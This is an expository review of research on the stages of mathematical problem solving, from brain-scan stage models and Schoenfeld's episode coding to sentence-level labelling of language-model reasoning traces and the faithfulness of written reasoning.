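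People also keep working to understand a problem after they have started solving it. *Exploring the episodic structure of algebra story problem solving* analyzes written solutions by a sizeable group of mathematically competent people, who alternated between understanding the problem and solving it. They often reasoned about the situation in the story, because algebraic notation may give little help in working out how the quantities are related. Suppose two trains leave a station in opposite directions at 50 and 70 kilometres an hour, and someone has to find when they will be 600 kilometres apart. She might calculate that they are 120 kilometres apart after one hour and 240 after two, and only through these calculations understand that the gap grows steadily and will reach 600 after five.

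### Finding stages in brain scans

Observers can only label what they see and hear. When someone solves a problem silently in her head, the traditional measure is how long she takes, which gives only the total time across all stages. Pyke and Thomson illustrate this with 7 + 4 in *Can a Model of Mental Math Problem Solving Be Applied to Cyber*. One person counts up four from 7, which takes little planning and a fair amount of calculation. Another sees that 7 + 3 is 10 and adds the remaining 1, which takes more planning and less calculation, but both could easily take the same total time.

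John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked with several colleagues on a way of measuring the parts separately. Some of their experiments use invented "pyramid problems". In these, 9$3 means "start at 9 and add three numbers, going down by one each time", so 9$3 = 9 + 8 + 7 = 24. Participants learn the rule and then solve problems in a brain scanner. The analysis combines a search for patterns across the whole brain with a statistical tool called a hidden semi-Markov model, and it goes roughly like this:

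1. The scanner takes a picture of brain activity every two seconds, divided into thousands of small blocks. Activity in many blocks rises and falls together, so the researchers can condense each picture into 20 numbers.
2. They assume that everyone goes through the same stages in the same order, and that each stage has its own typical pattern of activity. A stage can last longer on one problem than on another, and a solver can skip it. The stages are "hidden" because nobody observes them directly. "Semi-Markov" means that the model gives each stage its own range of likely durations.
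3. A computer starts with neutral values for the patterns and durations, calculates how probable the actual scans would be if those values were right, and adjusts them until the probability stops rising. It has to consider every way of dividing up each problem. For example, a problem that takes 14 seconds yields seven scans, and there are 20 ways to cut seven scans into four consecutive stretches. For each way, the computer multiplies the chance that each stage lasts that long by the chance of getting those scans during that stage. Then it adds up the results.
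4. The fitted model gives the probability that each scan belongs to each stage. Adding these probabilities and multiplying by two seconds gives an estimate of how long the stage lasted. If four scans have probabilities of 0.3, 1, 1 and 0.2 of belonging to planning, and the others have none, planning took about five seconds.
5. To choose the number of stages, the researchers fit models with one stage, two stages and so on. They leave one participant out each time, fit the model to everyone else, and see how well it predicts that person's scans. An extra stage has to improve the predictions for significantly more participants than chance would explain.

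This analysis produced four stages. The scans don't show what people were doing in each one, so the researchers had to infer it, and they interpreted the stages as encoding (taking in the problem), planning, solving and responding. "Solving" here means calculating the answer, which is narrower than the solving stage of a three-part test.

*Hidden Stages of Cognition Revealed in Patterns of Brain Activation*, by Anderson, Aryn Pyke and Jon Fincham (2016), tested whether the stages had been named correctly by varying the problems in ways that should affect particular stages. Planning took longer when the method was less obvious, solving when the answer required more calculations, and responding when the answer was harder to enter. *The Discovery of Processing Stages*, by Anderson, Zhang and colleagues, describes matching results from an earlier experiment with pyramid problems. Encoding took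 about the same time for different types of problem, as expected, since they all look much alike on the screen.

This is better evidence for stages than agreement between coders, because the stage names could have turned out to be wrong. If the stage labeled "planning" had taken longer on problems with more additions, the researchers would have had to rename it.

With one brain image every two seconds and four broad stages, the researchers can estimate when someone is calculating, but not what she is calculating. Anderson therefore overstated the result when he said that "we can tell what they are thinking each second", as quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Distinct Stages of Thinking Revealed by Brain Activity Patterns*.

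### How far to trust the four stages

The method can find real boundaries. Fincham, Lee and Anderson (2019), in *Spatiotemporal analysis of event‐related fMRI to reveal cognitive states*, tested it on an experiment in which they already knew when each activity ended and the next began. Twenty people studied a new arithmetic rule, watched for repeated letters, solved a problem with the rule, keyed in the answer, and watched for repeated letters again. A model with six stages placed the average boundaries between these activities within about 0.6 seconds of the correct times. It also tracked how the length of each activity varied from one problem to the next.

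The method is much less reliable for counting stages. In the same experiment, the leave-one-out procedure selected 12 stages, although there were only five activities. Some activities may well involve more than one mental stage, but the procedure also overcounts. When Fincham and colleagues generated 50 artificial data sets with exactly six stages and realistic noise, it selected between seven and 13 stages every time. It tended to split one stage in two or insert a short one to cover the transition between neighbouring stages.

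For the mathematical problems of 2016, the procedure selected five stages, but the researchers kept four because two of the five had similar patterns of activity. This was a sensible decision, though it makes the number four partly a matter of judgment. The number of stages may also depend on the instructions people receive. *The Discovery and Interpretation of Evidence Accumulation Stages* (van Maanen, Portoles and Borst, 2021) applied a related method to electrical recordings from the scalp, made while people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. It found an additional stage when people were asked to be accurate instead of fast.

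The experiments can't show what order the stages come in, because the method assumes the order. If someone planned, calculated, noticed a better approach and planned again, the model would still have to divide their work into one stretch of planning followed by one stretch of calculation.

The tasks also limit what the results mean. The 80 participants in the 2016 experiment had practised particular strategies before entering the scanner, and problems in this line of research took up to about 30 seconds. Some problems required people to extend what they had learned, but most were closer to exercises than to problems in the strict sense. The German groups also kept to the stated order on their routine tasks, so assuming a fixed order probably matters less here than it would with a hard geometry problem. The same finding is a reason not to apply the four stages to harder problems without further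 evidence.

### Whether the experiments could have shown a review stage

None of the four stages is a review of the answer, but the experiment's design left little chance of seeing one. Recording of each problem ended when the participant keyed in the answer, so the analysis left out any later thinking. Participants also had little reason to check their answers, because each answer turned green if it was right and red if it was wrong.

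She might have checked her answer before giving it. But checking a short sum can take a second or two, and Fincham and colleagues found that their method is poor at recovering stages shorter than two seconds. If she found a mistake and calculated again, the model would probably have counted the extra time as more solving.

A separate experiment looked at what happens after people answer a problem. Wintermute, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Brain Networks Supporting Execution of Mathematical Skills versus Acquisition of New Mathematical Competence*, taught people ordinary pyramid problems and then gave them unusual ones. Some only had harder arithmetic, such as 208$3, which is 208 + 207 + 206 = 621. Others required a change of method. In X$4 = 30, for example, participants had to find the starting number, perhaps by trial and error. The answer is 9, because 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 30. After each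 answer, the screen showed the correct solution for five seconds.

Wintermute and colleagues found one network of brain areas that was active mainly while people worked out the answer. Another was more active while they studied the solution afterwards, and it responded more strongly to unusual problems than to ordinary ones. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the stronger response. Problems with harder arithmetic took 14.7 seconds on average, compared with 11.7 for problems that only needed a new method, but the new-method problems produced more activity in this second network. Its activity during feedback also helped predict which participants would later master the unusual problems.

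So thinking about a solution afterward seems to have its own causes, mainly the need to change one's method. This is close to looking back in Pólya's sense but less like checking, since the participants were reading a correct solution that someone else had supplied. The second network was also active while people worked out unusual problems, so it may reflect a kind of thinking that people use throughout problem solving rather than in a separate stage.

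### Whether each stage is a separate ability

Even if planning and calculating are separate activities in the brain, the same people might be good at both. To find out, researchers have to measure each ability separately in many people and see how closely the scores correlate. Whole problems make this difficult because a student who can't make a plan never gets to carry one out, so researchers can't tell from her work how well she calculates.

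Meyer and Friege (2026), in *An atomized approach to assessing energy problem solving in physics*, got around this by cutting problems into parts. They tested German secondary-school students on problems about energy, with 530 students in the main study. Each part came with a correct solution to the parts before it, so an early failure didn't spoil the later scores:

- For representation, students chose the drawing that showed the given and unknown quantities correctly.
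- For planning, they received a correct drawing and chose an approach and an equation.
- For execution, they received a plan and filled in missing equations.
- For evaluation, they read a complete solution and answered questions about it in writing. One type of question asked what would change if, say, the hill that a car rolls down were twice as high. Students had to answer by physical reasoning, without calculating.

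The results fitted a model with four related abilities. The estimated correlations between them ranged from 0.20, for representation and planning, to 0.89, for execution and evaluation. Squaring these figures shows that the first pair share about 4% of their variation and the second about 79%. In a further analysis, planning and execution were only weakly related, but evaluation was almost impossible to separate from general problem-solving ability.

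A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is the format of the questions. Students chose from a list for the representation and planning questions but produced their own answers for execution and evaluation. Students who are good at writing out physics may do well on both execution and evaluation for that reason alone. The representation questions were also easy. In a pilot study, between 75% and 90% of students answered them correctly, and a question that nearly everyone gets right can't rank students very well.

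Meyer and Friege also compared 28 students' scores on the separate parts with their attempts at a complete written problem about whether a football can clear a fence. Success on the problem had a correlation of 0.57 with evaluation scores and 0.43 with execution scores, but close to zero with representation and planning scores. With so few students, these figures are only suggestive, but they cast doubt on the assumption that being good at each part amounts to being good at solving whole problems. Someone solving a complete problem has to decide what to do next, which a test that presents one part at a time doesn't require.

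Meyer and Friege checked whether questions with the same stage name measure something in common in students, and whether that differs from what the other questions measure. A staged test of machines needs the same check. Their problems were in physics, and the results might be different in mathematics.

### Comprehension, solving and review

The evidence for the three stages in the test by Liu and colleagues is uneven:

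| Claim | Comprehension | Solving | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers agree | Fairly well, but the border with exploring is hard to draw | Fairly well, with planning and implementing sometimes merged | Yes, for checks long enough to count as episodes |
| It comes in order | Usually starts early, then recurs | Alternates with comprehension and checking | Happens during the work as well as after it |
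| It has its own causes | Wording affects difficulty; brain scans tested only the reading of short formulas | Yes, with different causes for planning and calculating | Some evidence for reflecting on a supplied solution, little for checking one's own |
| It is a separate ability | Possibly, on easy physics questions | Planning and execution look like two abilities | Hard to separate from general ability |

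Solving has the strongest support of the stages, but the evidence supports dividing it into at least two, planning and calculating. The two respond to different changes in the problem, and in the physics test, students who were good at one were often not especially good at the other. A single score for "solving" therefore hides the distinction with the best evidence. Test designers would do better to ask for a plan and a calculation separately.

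Comprehension is harder to judge. Anderson's encoding stage covers reading an expression like 9$3 = X, which is very different from understanding a word problem. Word problems provide better evidence, because they can differ greatly in difficulty even when they require the same arithmetic. This suggests that understanding the text depends on different factors from doing the arithmetic, though a change of wording may also make the right plan easier or harder to see. People often keep working out what a problem means while they solve it, so a question asked at the start will miss some of their comprehension.

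The evidence that people review their work is clearer than the evidence that review is a separate stage. People check their work and learn from solutions at many points, and those who evaluate solutions well also tend to be able to produce them. A low score on review questions could therefore mean that the solver is weak at mathematics generally. To show a specific weakness in reviewing, a tester would have to compare solvers who do equally well on everything else.

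## Coding a solution attempt into episodes

To see how a solver decides what to do next, researchers need a record of a whole attempt and a way to divide it up. *Episodes and Executive Decisions in Mathematical Problem Solving* (Schoenfeld, 1981) describes an early version of the usual method, which was meant to capture the "managerial" side of problem solving and its effect on success. Since 2025, computer scientists have applied a version of this method to the reasoning traces of language models, keeping most of the labels but shrinking the labeled unit from several minutes to a single sentence. The smaller unit affects nearly everything a tester can learn from the labels.

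### Schoenfeld's procedure

The original procedure has four steps:

1. Record someone working on an unfamiliar problem. People on their own think aloud. People in pairs talk to each other, which tends to bring out more of their thinking.
2. Cut the recording into episodes. Rott (2013), in *Process Regulation in the Problem-Solving Processes of Fifth Graders*, quotes Schoenfeld's definition of an episode as a period spent on "one large task" or on closely related tasks that serve the same goal. The coder therefore cuts where the goal changes, and not at every new calculation.
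3. Label each episode with one of Schoenfeld's six activities, from reading to verifying.
4. Go back to the joins between episodes and examine what the solver decided there. Schoenfeld held that decisions at these points, or their absence, "will make or break a solution".

The coder also marks local assessments, which are brief judgments about how the work is going. A student makes one when she glances at a length she has just calculated and says "that can't be right, it's negative". The coder marks a verification episode only if the student then spends a stretch of time checking.

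The students and the mathematician on Schoenfeld's tapes differ most in the transitions between episodes. The pair who followed one approach for twenty minutes made their only real decision quickly, just after reading the problem. The mathematician said "Hmm. I don't know exactly where to start here" and then analyzed the problem for two minutes.

### What changed after a course

Schoenfeld also used the method to see whether students could learn control. In a college problem-solving course, students spent about a third of class time working in small groups. The instructor walked around and could ask any group at any time what exactly they were doing, why, and how the result would help them. At first the students didn't know how to answer. Because the instructor kept asking, they began to discuss the answers in advance, and by the end of the term this had become a habit.

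One pair of students, recorded after the course, started badly. They based their first approach on an unfounded assumption, noticed this after a few minutes, and switched to another poor approach that kept them calculating for eight and a half minutes. Then one of them said they were getting nowhere and suggested starting again. They found a solution soon afterwards. Schoenfeld is more impressed that they stopped twice, which gave them a chance to solve the problem, than by the solution itself, which depends partly on luck and on what the students happened to know.

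The share of attempts in which students stuck to their first direction regardless of how it was going fell from about 60% before the course to under 20% afterwards, and the students also solved more problems. This is better evidence than a simple correlation because the students' behaviour changed after Schoenfeld changed the teaching. However, control was only one of the course's major goals, so other things the students learned may also have helped them solve more problems.

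Schoenfeld called this sort of attempt a "wild goose chase" but never defined it exactly. Rott needed a definition to study children aged 10 to 12, who worked in pairs at a university in Hanover. Rott counted an attempt as a wild goose chase if, apart from reading, it contained only exploration, or only analysis and exploration. Of 88 attempts, 32 fitted the definition, and five of those (16%) ended in a mostly or fully correct solution, compared with 40 of the other 56 (71%). Rott seems to have counted each child separately, so the 88 results aren't independent, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. As with the university students in northern Germany, failure may explain the missing stages rather than the other way round.

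Good control doesn't guarantee success either. In *Profiles of Some Non-Routine Problem Solving Episodes*, Scott tried to replicate some of Schoenfeld's results with a problem about staircase numbers, which are sums of two or more consecutive positive integers, such as 9 = 4 + 5. Every positive integer is a staircase number except the powers of two. A doctoral student in topology announced each change of direction and often acted on assessments of the work, but never thought of trying the first few cases and made less progress than anyone else. Two first-year students did try them and noticed the pattern with powers of two, although they rarely acted on their assessments.

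The most successful solver, who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, showed hardly any control on tape. But this solver often fell silent for 10 to 20 seconds, almost always just before changing activity. Scott reasonably concluded that the decisions were probably conscious but unspoken, and a coder can count only the decisions that people voice.

### From minutes to sentences

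Li and colleagues labelled 38 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, two from each of 19 categories of SAT mathematics question. They used Schoenfeld's six labels and a seventh, Monitor, for moments of hesitation between episodes. Two of the researchers drafted a guidebook and tried it on five solutions each, and three trained annotators then labelled the rest.

Li and colleagues soon ran into a difficulty that is less pressing with tapes. A model's check of an answer may run for several paragraphs and include sentences that plan the check, calculate or express hesitation. A sentence that plans the check could be coded as planning or verification, depending on whether the coder considers the sentence alone or the whole passage. They therefore labeled the text at two levels, first marking each of 915 paragraphs as general work, exploring or verifying, and then giving each of the 3,087 sentences one of the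 seven labels.

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* presents a larger version called ThinkARM. It covers 1,500 responses from 15 models to 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH. The responses contain 410,991 sentences, or about 274 each. ThinkARM adds an eighth label, Answer, for sentences that state a result for the whole problem, and drops the paragraph labels to simplify coding at this scale.

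ThinkARM used OpenAI's GPT-5 to label the sentences because labelling so much text by hand was impractical. For each batch of sentences, GPT-5 received the guidebook, the problem, the whole response, and the earlier sentences with their labels, and it had to give a short reason for each new label. To test this method, the researchers labelled all the responses to nine of the problems by hand and compared four models' labels with the human labels. GPT-5 matched the human labels slightly better than GPT-4.1 did.

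### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two coders may agree often simply because one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders label 100 sentences and agree on 80 of them. Each coder labels 40% of the sentences Implement, 30% Analyze, 20% Verify and 10% Explore. If they had assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would have chosen Implement for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the sentences, Analyze for 9%, Verify for 4% and Explore for 1%, so they would have agreed on 30% by chance. Kappa is the proportion of the possible agreement beyond chance that the coders achieved, which here is (0.80 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.71.

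Now suppose that both coders label 90% of the sentences Implement and 10% Verify. They would agree on 82% of the sentences by chance, so the same 80% agreement would be slightly below that. The 85% figure for the German geometry students isn't corrected for chance, so it can't be compared directly with a kappa.

GPT-5 gave the same label as the ThinkARM researchers to 86.3% of 7,799 sentences. Chance agreement was about 20%, so kappa is 0.83. The ThinkARM paper cites 7,067 sentences, apparently leaving out those from non-reasoning models. Agreement was high, but the sentences came from only nine problems, and the paper doesn't report how well the human coders agreed with one another.

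Li and colleagues set aside 30% of the SAT solution data for testing and report that GPT-4.1 matched the human label for 80.5% of the sentences in it, with a kappa of 0.76. Over the whole data set, apparently with the same instructions, it matched only 68.1%, and they don't explain the difference in the main text. The guidebook helped, since GPT-4.1 matched 59.5% without any guidance.

A coder can also have a good kappa and still be consistently biased. In the test data, people labelled about 20% of the sentences Verify, while GPT-4.1 labelled about 28% that way. Anyone relying on GPT-4.1 would have considerably overestimated how much R1 checks its work. GPT-5's main bias in ThinkARM was to label analysis as implementation. It labelled 38% of the hand-labelled sentences Implement and 14% Analyze, while the human coders labelled 34% Implement and 18% Analyze. A difference of three or four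 percentage points between two models could therefore come from the coder, especially if the models write in different styles.

### One attempt coded both ways

The table shows how changing the unit affects the coding of a short invented solution to another question about staircase numbers: how many ways are there to write 15 as a sum of two or more consecutive positive integers? The middle column follows ThinkARM's guidebook. The last column shows how the same solution would be coded if a student had said it aloud over about four minutes.

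| Sentence | Sentence label | Episode |
|---|---|---|
| I need the number of ways to write 15 as a sum of consecutive positive integers. | Read | Reading |
| Hmm. | Monitor | Exploration |
| Maybe I could try a few short runs. | Explore | Exploration |
| 7 + 8 = 15. | Implement | Exploration |
| 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. | Implement | Exploration |
| A run of k numbers starting at a adds up to ka + k(k − 1)/2. | Analyze | Planning and implementation |
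| So I'll set that equal to 15 for each k and solve for a. | Plan | Planning and implementation |
| k = 2, 3, 4 and 5 give a = 7, 4, 9/4 and 1. | Implement | Planning and implementation |
| k = 6 gives a = 0 and larger values give negative numbers, so I can stop. | Implement | Planning and implementation |
| Let me check the last one: 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. | Verify | Planning and implementation |
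| So there are 3 ways. | Answer | Planning and implementation |

The student's attempt has three episodes, none of them verification. Her check takes only a few seconds, so a coder following Schoenfeld marks it as a local assessment. When the attempt is coded by sentence, the same check is one of 11 sentences, so Verify makes up 9% of the attempt. The two studies count different things, so comparing their results doesn't show that a model verifies more than the German geometry students did.

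Exploration changes in the opposite direction. The student explores for four sentences, but only the one beginning with "Maybe" is labeled Explore. Under the guidebook, coders label a calculation as Implement even when it follows a sentence like "Maybe we can try". A trace could therefore consist mostly of trying things out and still have a low share for Explore.

The wild goose chase, probably Schoenfeld's best-known finding, almost disappears when each sentence is coded separately. If a student spends twenty minutes calculating areas that have nothing to do with the question, a coder following Schoenfeld records one long exploration. A coder working sentence by sentence labels nearly all of it Implement, just as they would a direct, correct solution. Li and colleagues' paragraph labels would keep some of the difference, which is a good reason to bring them back.

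Scott, working from tapes, already couldn't reliably separate analysis from planning and implementing. He suggested that when a coder examines analysis in "microscopic" detail, it looks like a string of small plans, each carried out immediately. Coding sentence by sentence requires that level of detail, so it isn't surprising that GPT-5 confused Analyze with Implement more often than any other pair.

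The student's attempt has two transitions between episodes, and a coder can consider whether each was wise. Switching from trying examples to looking for a formula was wise, because the examples alone would not have shown when to stop. The sentence coding has ten transitions, and a typical ThinkARM response has more than 250. A computer can count how often one label follows another, but the count doesn't show whether any of the decisions was good.

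The label Monitor doesn't fill this gap. Under ThinkARM's guidebook, it covers short remarks with no mathematical content, such as "Wait" and "Let me think". Schoenfeld's mathematician remarked that only a particular technique was still needed. This is monitoring, but it has mathematical content, so under the guidebook it would get a different label. Human coders also find such remarks difficult. Rott's team could not code local assessments reliably from Schoenfeld's description and examples, and switched to a different system for them.

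### How models divide their text

ThinkARM measures how much of each model's text falls under each label by counting tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The table gives some of the results, rounded to whole percentages. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B appears twice because it can answer with or without a long reasoning trace.

| Model | Read | Analyze | Plan | Implement | Explore | Verify | Answer | Monitor | Tokens per response |
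|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 31 | 6 | 36 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 9,250 |
| Qwen-3-32B, with reasoning | 3 | 26 | 8 | 37 | 12 | 11 | 3 | 2 | 12,931 |
| Qwen-3-32B, without reasoning | 7 | 13 | 7 | 66 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2,649 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 23 | 13 | 41 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 690 |
| o3-mini, final answer only | 6 | 32 | 8 | 35 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 1,027 |

The two Qwen rows are the fairest comparison. With reasoning, the model writes nearly five times as much, but the increase is very uneven. Text labelled Implement grows from 1,742 to 4,767 tokens per response, Verify from 91 to 1,363, and Explore from 26 to 1,495.

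The ThinkARM paper says that standard models devote most of their text to implementation. This is true of three of the five standard models tested, but not of GPT-4o or the older Qwen-2.5. The share of text spent exploring separates standard models from reasoning models more clearly. It is 9% to 14% for the reasoning models whose traces are public and below 3% for the standard ones.

However, that comparison is between a draft and a finished solution. OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model, but its traces are hidden, and its final answers contain about as little exploring as the standard models' answers. Similarly, a mathematician's published proof rarely includes the failed attempts that came before it. A tester has to know whether the labels come from a reasoning trace or a final answer to tell whether a model explored.

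The labels also follow a rough order, which ThinkARM calls a "cognitive heartbeat". It divides every response into 25 equal parts and looks at where each label tends to fall. Read drops off sharply after the start, while Analyze, Plan and Explore decline more gradually. Implement peaks in the middle, Verify rises steadily, Monitor is most common at the beginning and end, and Answer comes almost entirely at the end.

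The name suggests more regularity than the data can show. The researchers scaled the curves so that each label adds up to 100% over a response, so the Verify curve shows when checking happens, but not how much checking there is compared with calculation at any moment. The curves are also averages over many responses. If one model checks its work a third of the way through and again at the end, and another checks halfway through and again at the end, the average rises towards the end even though both models also checked earlier.

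The same data contain plenty of doubling back. Sequences such as Explore–Monitor and Verify–Explore were among those that best distinguished a reasoning trace from a final answer or from a standard model's response. Length must explain part of this, because the researchers recorded only whether a sequence appeared, and a 10,000-token response has many more chances to contain it than a 1,000-token one.

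On easy questions, the proportions depend heavily on the model. The researchers also labelled responses to 50 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Verify made up 56% of the text from Qwen-3-32B with reasoning, up from 11% on the olympiad problems, but 8% of the text from R1. Exploration made up 7% of R1's text, whereas the German students showed none on routine tasks. Either such questions are still problems for R1 in some sense, which is hard to believe, or R1 writes "maybe" in places where a person would simply continue.

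### Exploring and wrong answers

ThinkARM then tested whether the labels could predict which answers were correct. It described each of 500 traces from five reasoning models with about 75 numbers, including the trace's length, the share of text under each label, and how often each label followed each other label. It then fitted a lasso logistic regression, which gives each number a weight, pushes weak weights to zero, and converts the weighted sum into a probability that the answer is correct.

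These were some of the largest weights:

| Feature of the trace | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explore followed by Monitor | +0.41 |
| Explore followed by Analyze | +0.31 |
| Share of text under Verify | +0.21 |
| Total length | −0.36 |
| Explore followed by Answer | −0.41 |
| Explore followed by Verify | −0.45 |
| Share of text under Explore | −0.54 |

The researchers put all the features on a common scale, so each weight refers to an increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between traces. If a trace has a 50% chance of being correct, that chance rises to about 60% when Explore is followed by Monitor one standard deviation more often and everything else stays the same. It falls from 50% to about 37% if the share of exploring is one standard deviation higher instead.

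The regression doesn't include the difficulty of the problem, which could produce much of this pattern. A hard problem makes a model explore for longer and also makes a wrong answer more likely. The negative weight for total length fits this explanation. Success may also shorten exploration, because a model that happens to find the right idea early can stop looking. So the regression alone doesn't show that models should explore less and pause more when they do.

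The individual weights are also uncertain. Many of the features are correlated, since a trace with a lot of exploring has more moves from exploring to everything else. When features overlap, the lasso may keep one and drop another that would have predicted almost as well, and a different set of 500 traces might reverse the choice. The researchers report the weights but not how well they predict new traces. The negative weight for Explore followed by Verify is also hard to reconcile with the idea that checking helps. The researchers suggest that these checks came too early, before the model had a definite idea to check. They may be right, but the regression doesn't test this explanation.

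A better comparison would have each model attempt the same problem many times and compare its correct attempts with its wrong ones, which would remove differences in difficulty. To test for a cause, a tester could stop the model after a sentence labelled Explore, insert "Wait, is this getting me anywhere?", and let it continue. Other traces would get an irrelevant remark of the same length at the same point. If only the first kind of remark raised accuracy, that would suggest that pausing to check progress after exploration helps. Schoenfeld similarly asked students how their approach would help them.

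### Whether the traces match human behaviour

Li and colleagues call Schoenfeld's theory a "rigorously validated" way of examining how experts and novices solve problems, and the guidebook for ThinkARM repeats the phrase. Both say that the theory rests on hundreds of hours of recordings. The hundred or so student tapes in Schoenfeld's 1992 chapter would last about 33 hours at twenty minutes each, though there may well have been other recordings.

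The theory has evidence behind it. Trained coders agree reasonably well about episodes, wild goose chases usually fail, and students' behaviour changed after the course. Rott also had about a quarter of the children's attempts independently coded for metacognition using a separate system. Almost every transition between episodes contained some metacognitive activity, which supports Schoenfeld's view that transitions are important. But Scott found that some labels were ambiguous and that Schoenfeld had illustrated the method with only a handful of examples, so it would be fairer to describe the theory as widely used and partly tested.

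The evidence concerns long episodes in human attempts, so it doesn't necessarily apply to single sentences written by a machine. The ThinkARM paper offers some evidence of its own, that sentences with different labels use different words. "Maybe" and "suspect" are typical of Explore, for example. But the guidebook lists phrases such as "Maybe we can try" as signs of exploring, so "maybe" was bound to appear in the sentences GPT-5 gave that label, and the result shows that GPT-5 followed the guidebook.

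Li and colleagues go further and say that the order of labels in R1's solutions shows "a strong alignment with human behaviors". Their evidence is a table of how often each label follows another. Apart from repeats of the same label, the most likely moves were from Read to Analyze, from Plan to Implement, and from Explore to Analyze. They didn't code any human attempts alongside R1's, so they had no human table for comparison. ThinkARM's corpus also contains only text from models.

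Some of these moves also follow from the definitions. The guidebook defines Plan as announcing the next step and Implement as carrying it out, so anyone who announces a step and then does it moves from Plan to Implement, even when following a recipe.

A real comparison wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could record people thinking aloud about the same questions, split the transcripts into sentences, and have the same coders use the same guidebook on both the human and model transcripts. They would also have to measure how much people differ from one another, because otherwise "close to human" would mean little. They would need to choose the questions carefully too, since many SAT questions are routine exercises for a capable student. Schoenfeld points out that wild goose chases generally don't appear in routine exercises, where students can tell from the context which technique to use.

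Even a close match would be open to interpretation. ThinkARM included a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) that had been trained on R1's output. It is a tiny fraction of R1's size, yet it divides its text among the eight labels in nearly the same way. A model can evidently pick up this distribution by imitation, and reasoning models have also been trained on a great deal of mathematics explained by people, so they could have picked up a human-like distribution the same way. Counting labels cannot settle whether the text reflects what produced the answer, which is known as the problem of faithfulness.

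### Comparing a model with itself

The labels are most useful for showing how training changes a model, because the same coder can apply the same rules to very similar text from before and after. ThinkARM made this comparison for three methods that make the small model reason more briefly. The model's responses averaged 9,897 tokens originally, 2,437 after L1, 4,054 after ThinkPrune, and 5,312 after a method by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette.

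The total variation distance measures how much the division of text among the eight labels has changed. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the eight shares, and it gives the proportion of text that would have to change labels to turn one distribution into the other. The distance is about 14% for L1, about 12% for ThinkPrune, and about 6% for the third method.

Shares are easier to interpret alongside token counts. With L1, the share for Read rose from 4% to 9%, but the model wrote fewer tokens under Read than before. The share grew only because the rest of the response shrank more. Verify fell from 1,131 tokens to 170, a cut of 85%, while the whole response shrank by about 75%, so L1 reduced checking more than most other activities.

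In 2026, *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* applied the same labels and distance to a new training method. The researchers stopped a model at several points in its reasoning, usually just before it wrote "Wait", and had it give a provisional answer. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens, then trained it to predict that confidence. Although the training did not reward short responses, four models wrote 10% to 19% less on average across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, with no significant change in accuracy.

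The models might have become briefer by giving up something useful, such as checking, so the researchers labelled traces from 16 attempts at each problem in the 2025 AIME, before and after training. The new method changed each label's share of the text only a little, while L1, ThinkPrune and one other method changed the shares much more, particularly for Implement, Explore and Verify. This makes it unlikely that the new method shortened the traces mainly by cutting checks. But a check that catches an error and one that repeats it both count as Verify, so the models could have kept the same share of checking and become worse at it.

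## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A coder who labels a sentence Verify is describing the text. To conclude that the solver checked something, the coder must also assume that the text reflects what the solver did. Psychologists argued for decades about whether this assumption holds for people, and their arguments also help in judging machines.

### When people's reports can be trusted

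Ericsson and Simon sort verbal reports into three levels, according to how much work the speaker has to do. At Level 1, she voices words she has in mind, such as "six fours are twenty-four". At Level 2, she first has to put something into words, such as a triangle she is picturing. At Level 3, she has to filter her thoughts or infer something, such as when the experimenter asks for the reason for each step. Reporting should change how she thinks only when she is asked for things she would not otherwise have attended to.

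Practice also limits what people can report. A student who has done the same kind of sum fifty times may have no intermediate thoughts to voice, so think-aloud protocols reveal more about how people solve unfamiliar problems than about how they do routine exercises. Even for unfamiliar problems, the protocols have gaps. The Carnegie Foundation's *The Think-Aloud Protocol* (2007) recounts that Ericsson and Simon compared a protocol to a dolphin at sea, whose path an observer has to infer from the moments when it surfaces.

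The best-known doubts about self-explanation come from a 1977 article by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. More generally, people explaining their own behaviour afterwards did no better than onlookers at identifying what had influenced it. Ericsson and Simon reply that the shoppers had never attended to position, so they had no memory of its influence to report. This is a reasonable defence of think-aloud protocols, but it limits their use, because a person can report what she was thinking about without knowing what caused her choice.

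In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while working with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud made practically no difference to how well people did (a correlation of −0.03), though it tended to slow them down. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against the objection that plain thinking aloud disturbs the work, but it doesn't show that people's accounts are complete, because someone could work undisturbed and still leave things out.

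Instructions can influence how people say they solved an arithmetic problem. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling stories*, found that adults reported using a strategy more often when the instructions favoured it. Asking a student or a machine "Did you check your answer?" may influence the reply in the same way.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A language model calculates each token internally, writes it, and then reads it back as part of the input for the next one. Its reasoning trace is therefore more like scratch paper than like a person saying aloud what is in their short-term memory. Later steps can use what is written, but the trace doesn't show how the model produced each line.

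Interpretability researchers, who study these internal calculations, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They found two routes running in parallel:

1. One route works with rough sizes. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at a sum near 92.
2. The other works with last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, a fact the model has memorised in much the way children memorise addition tables.
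3. The model combines the two results. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

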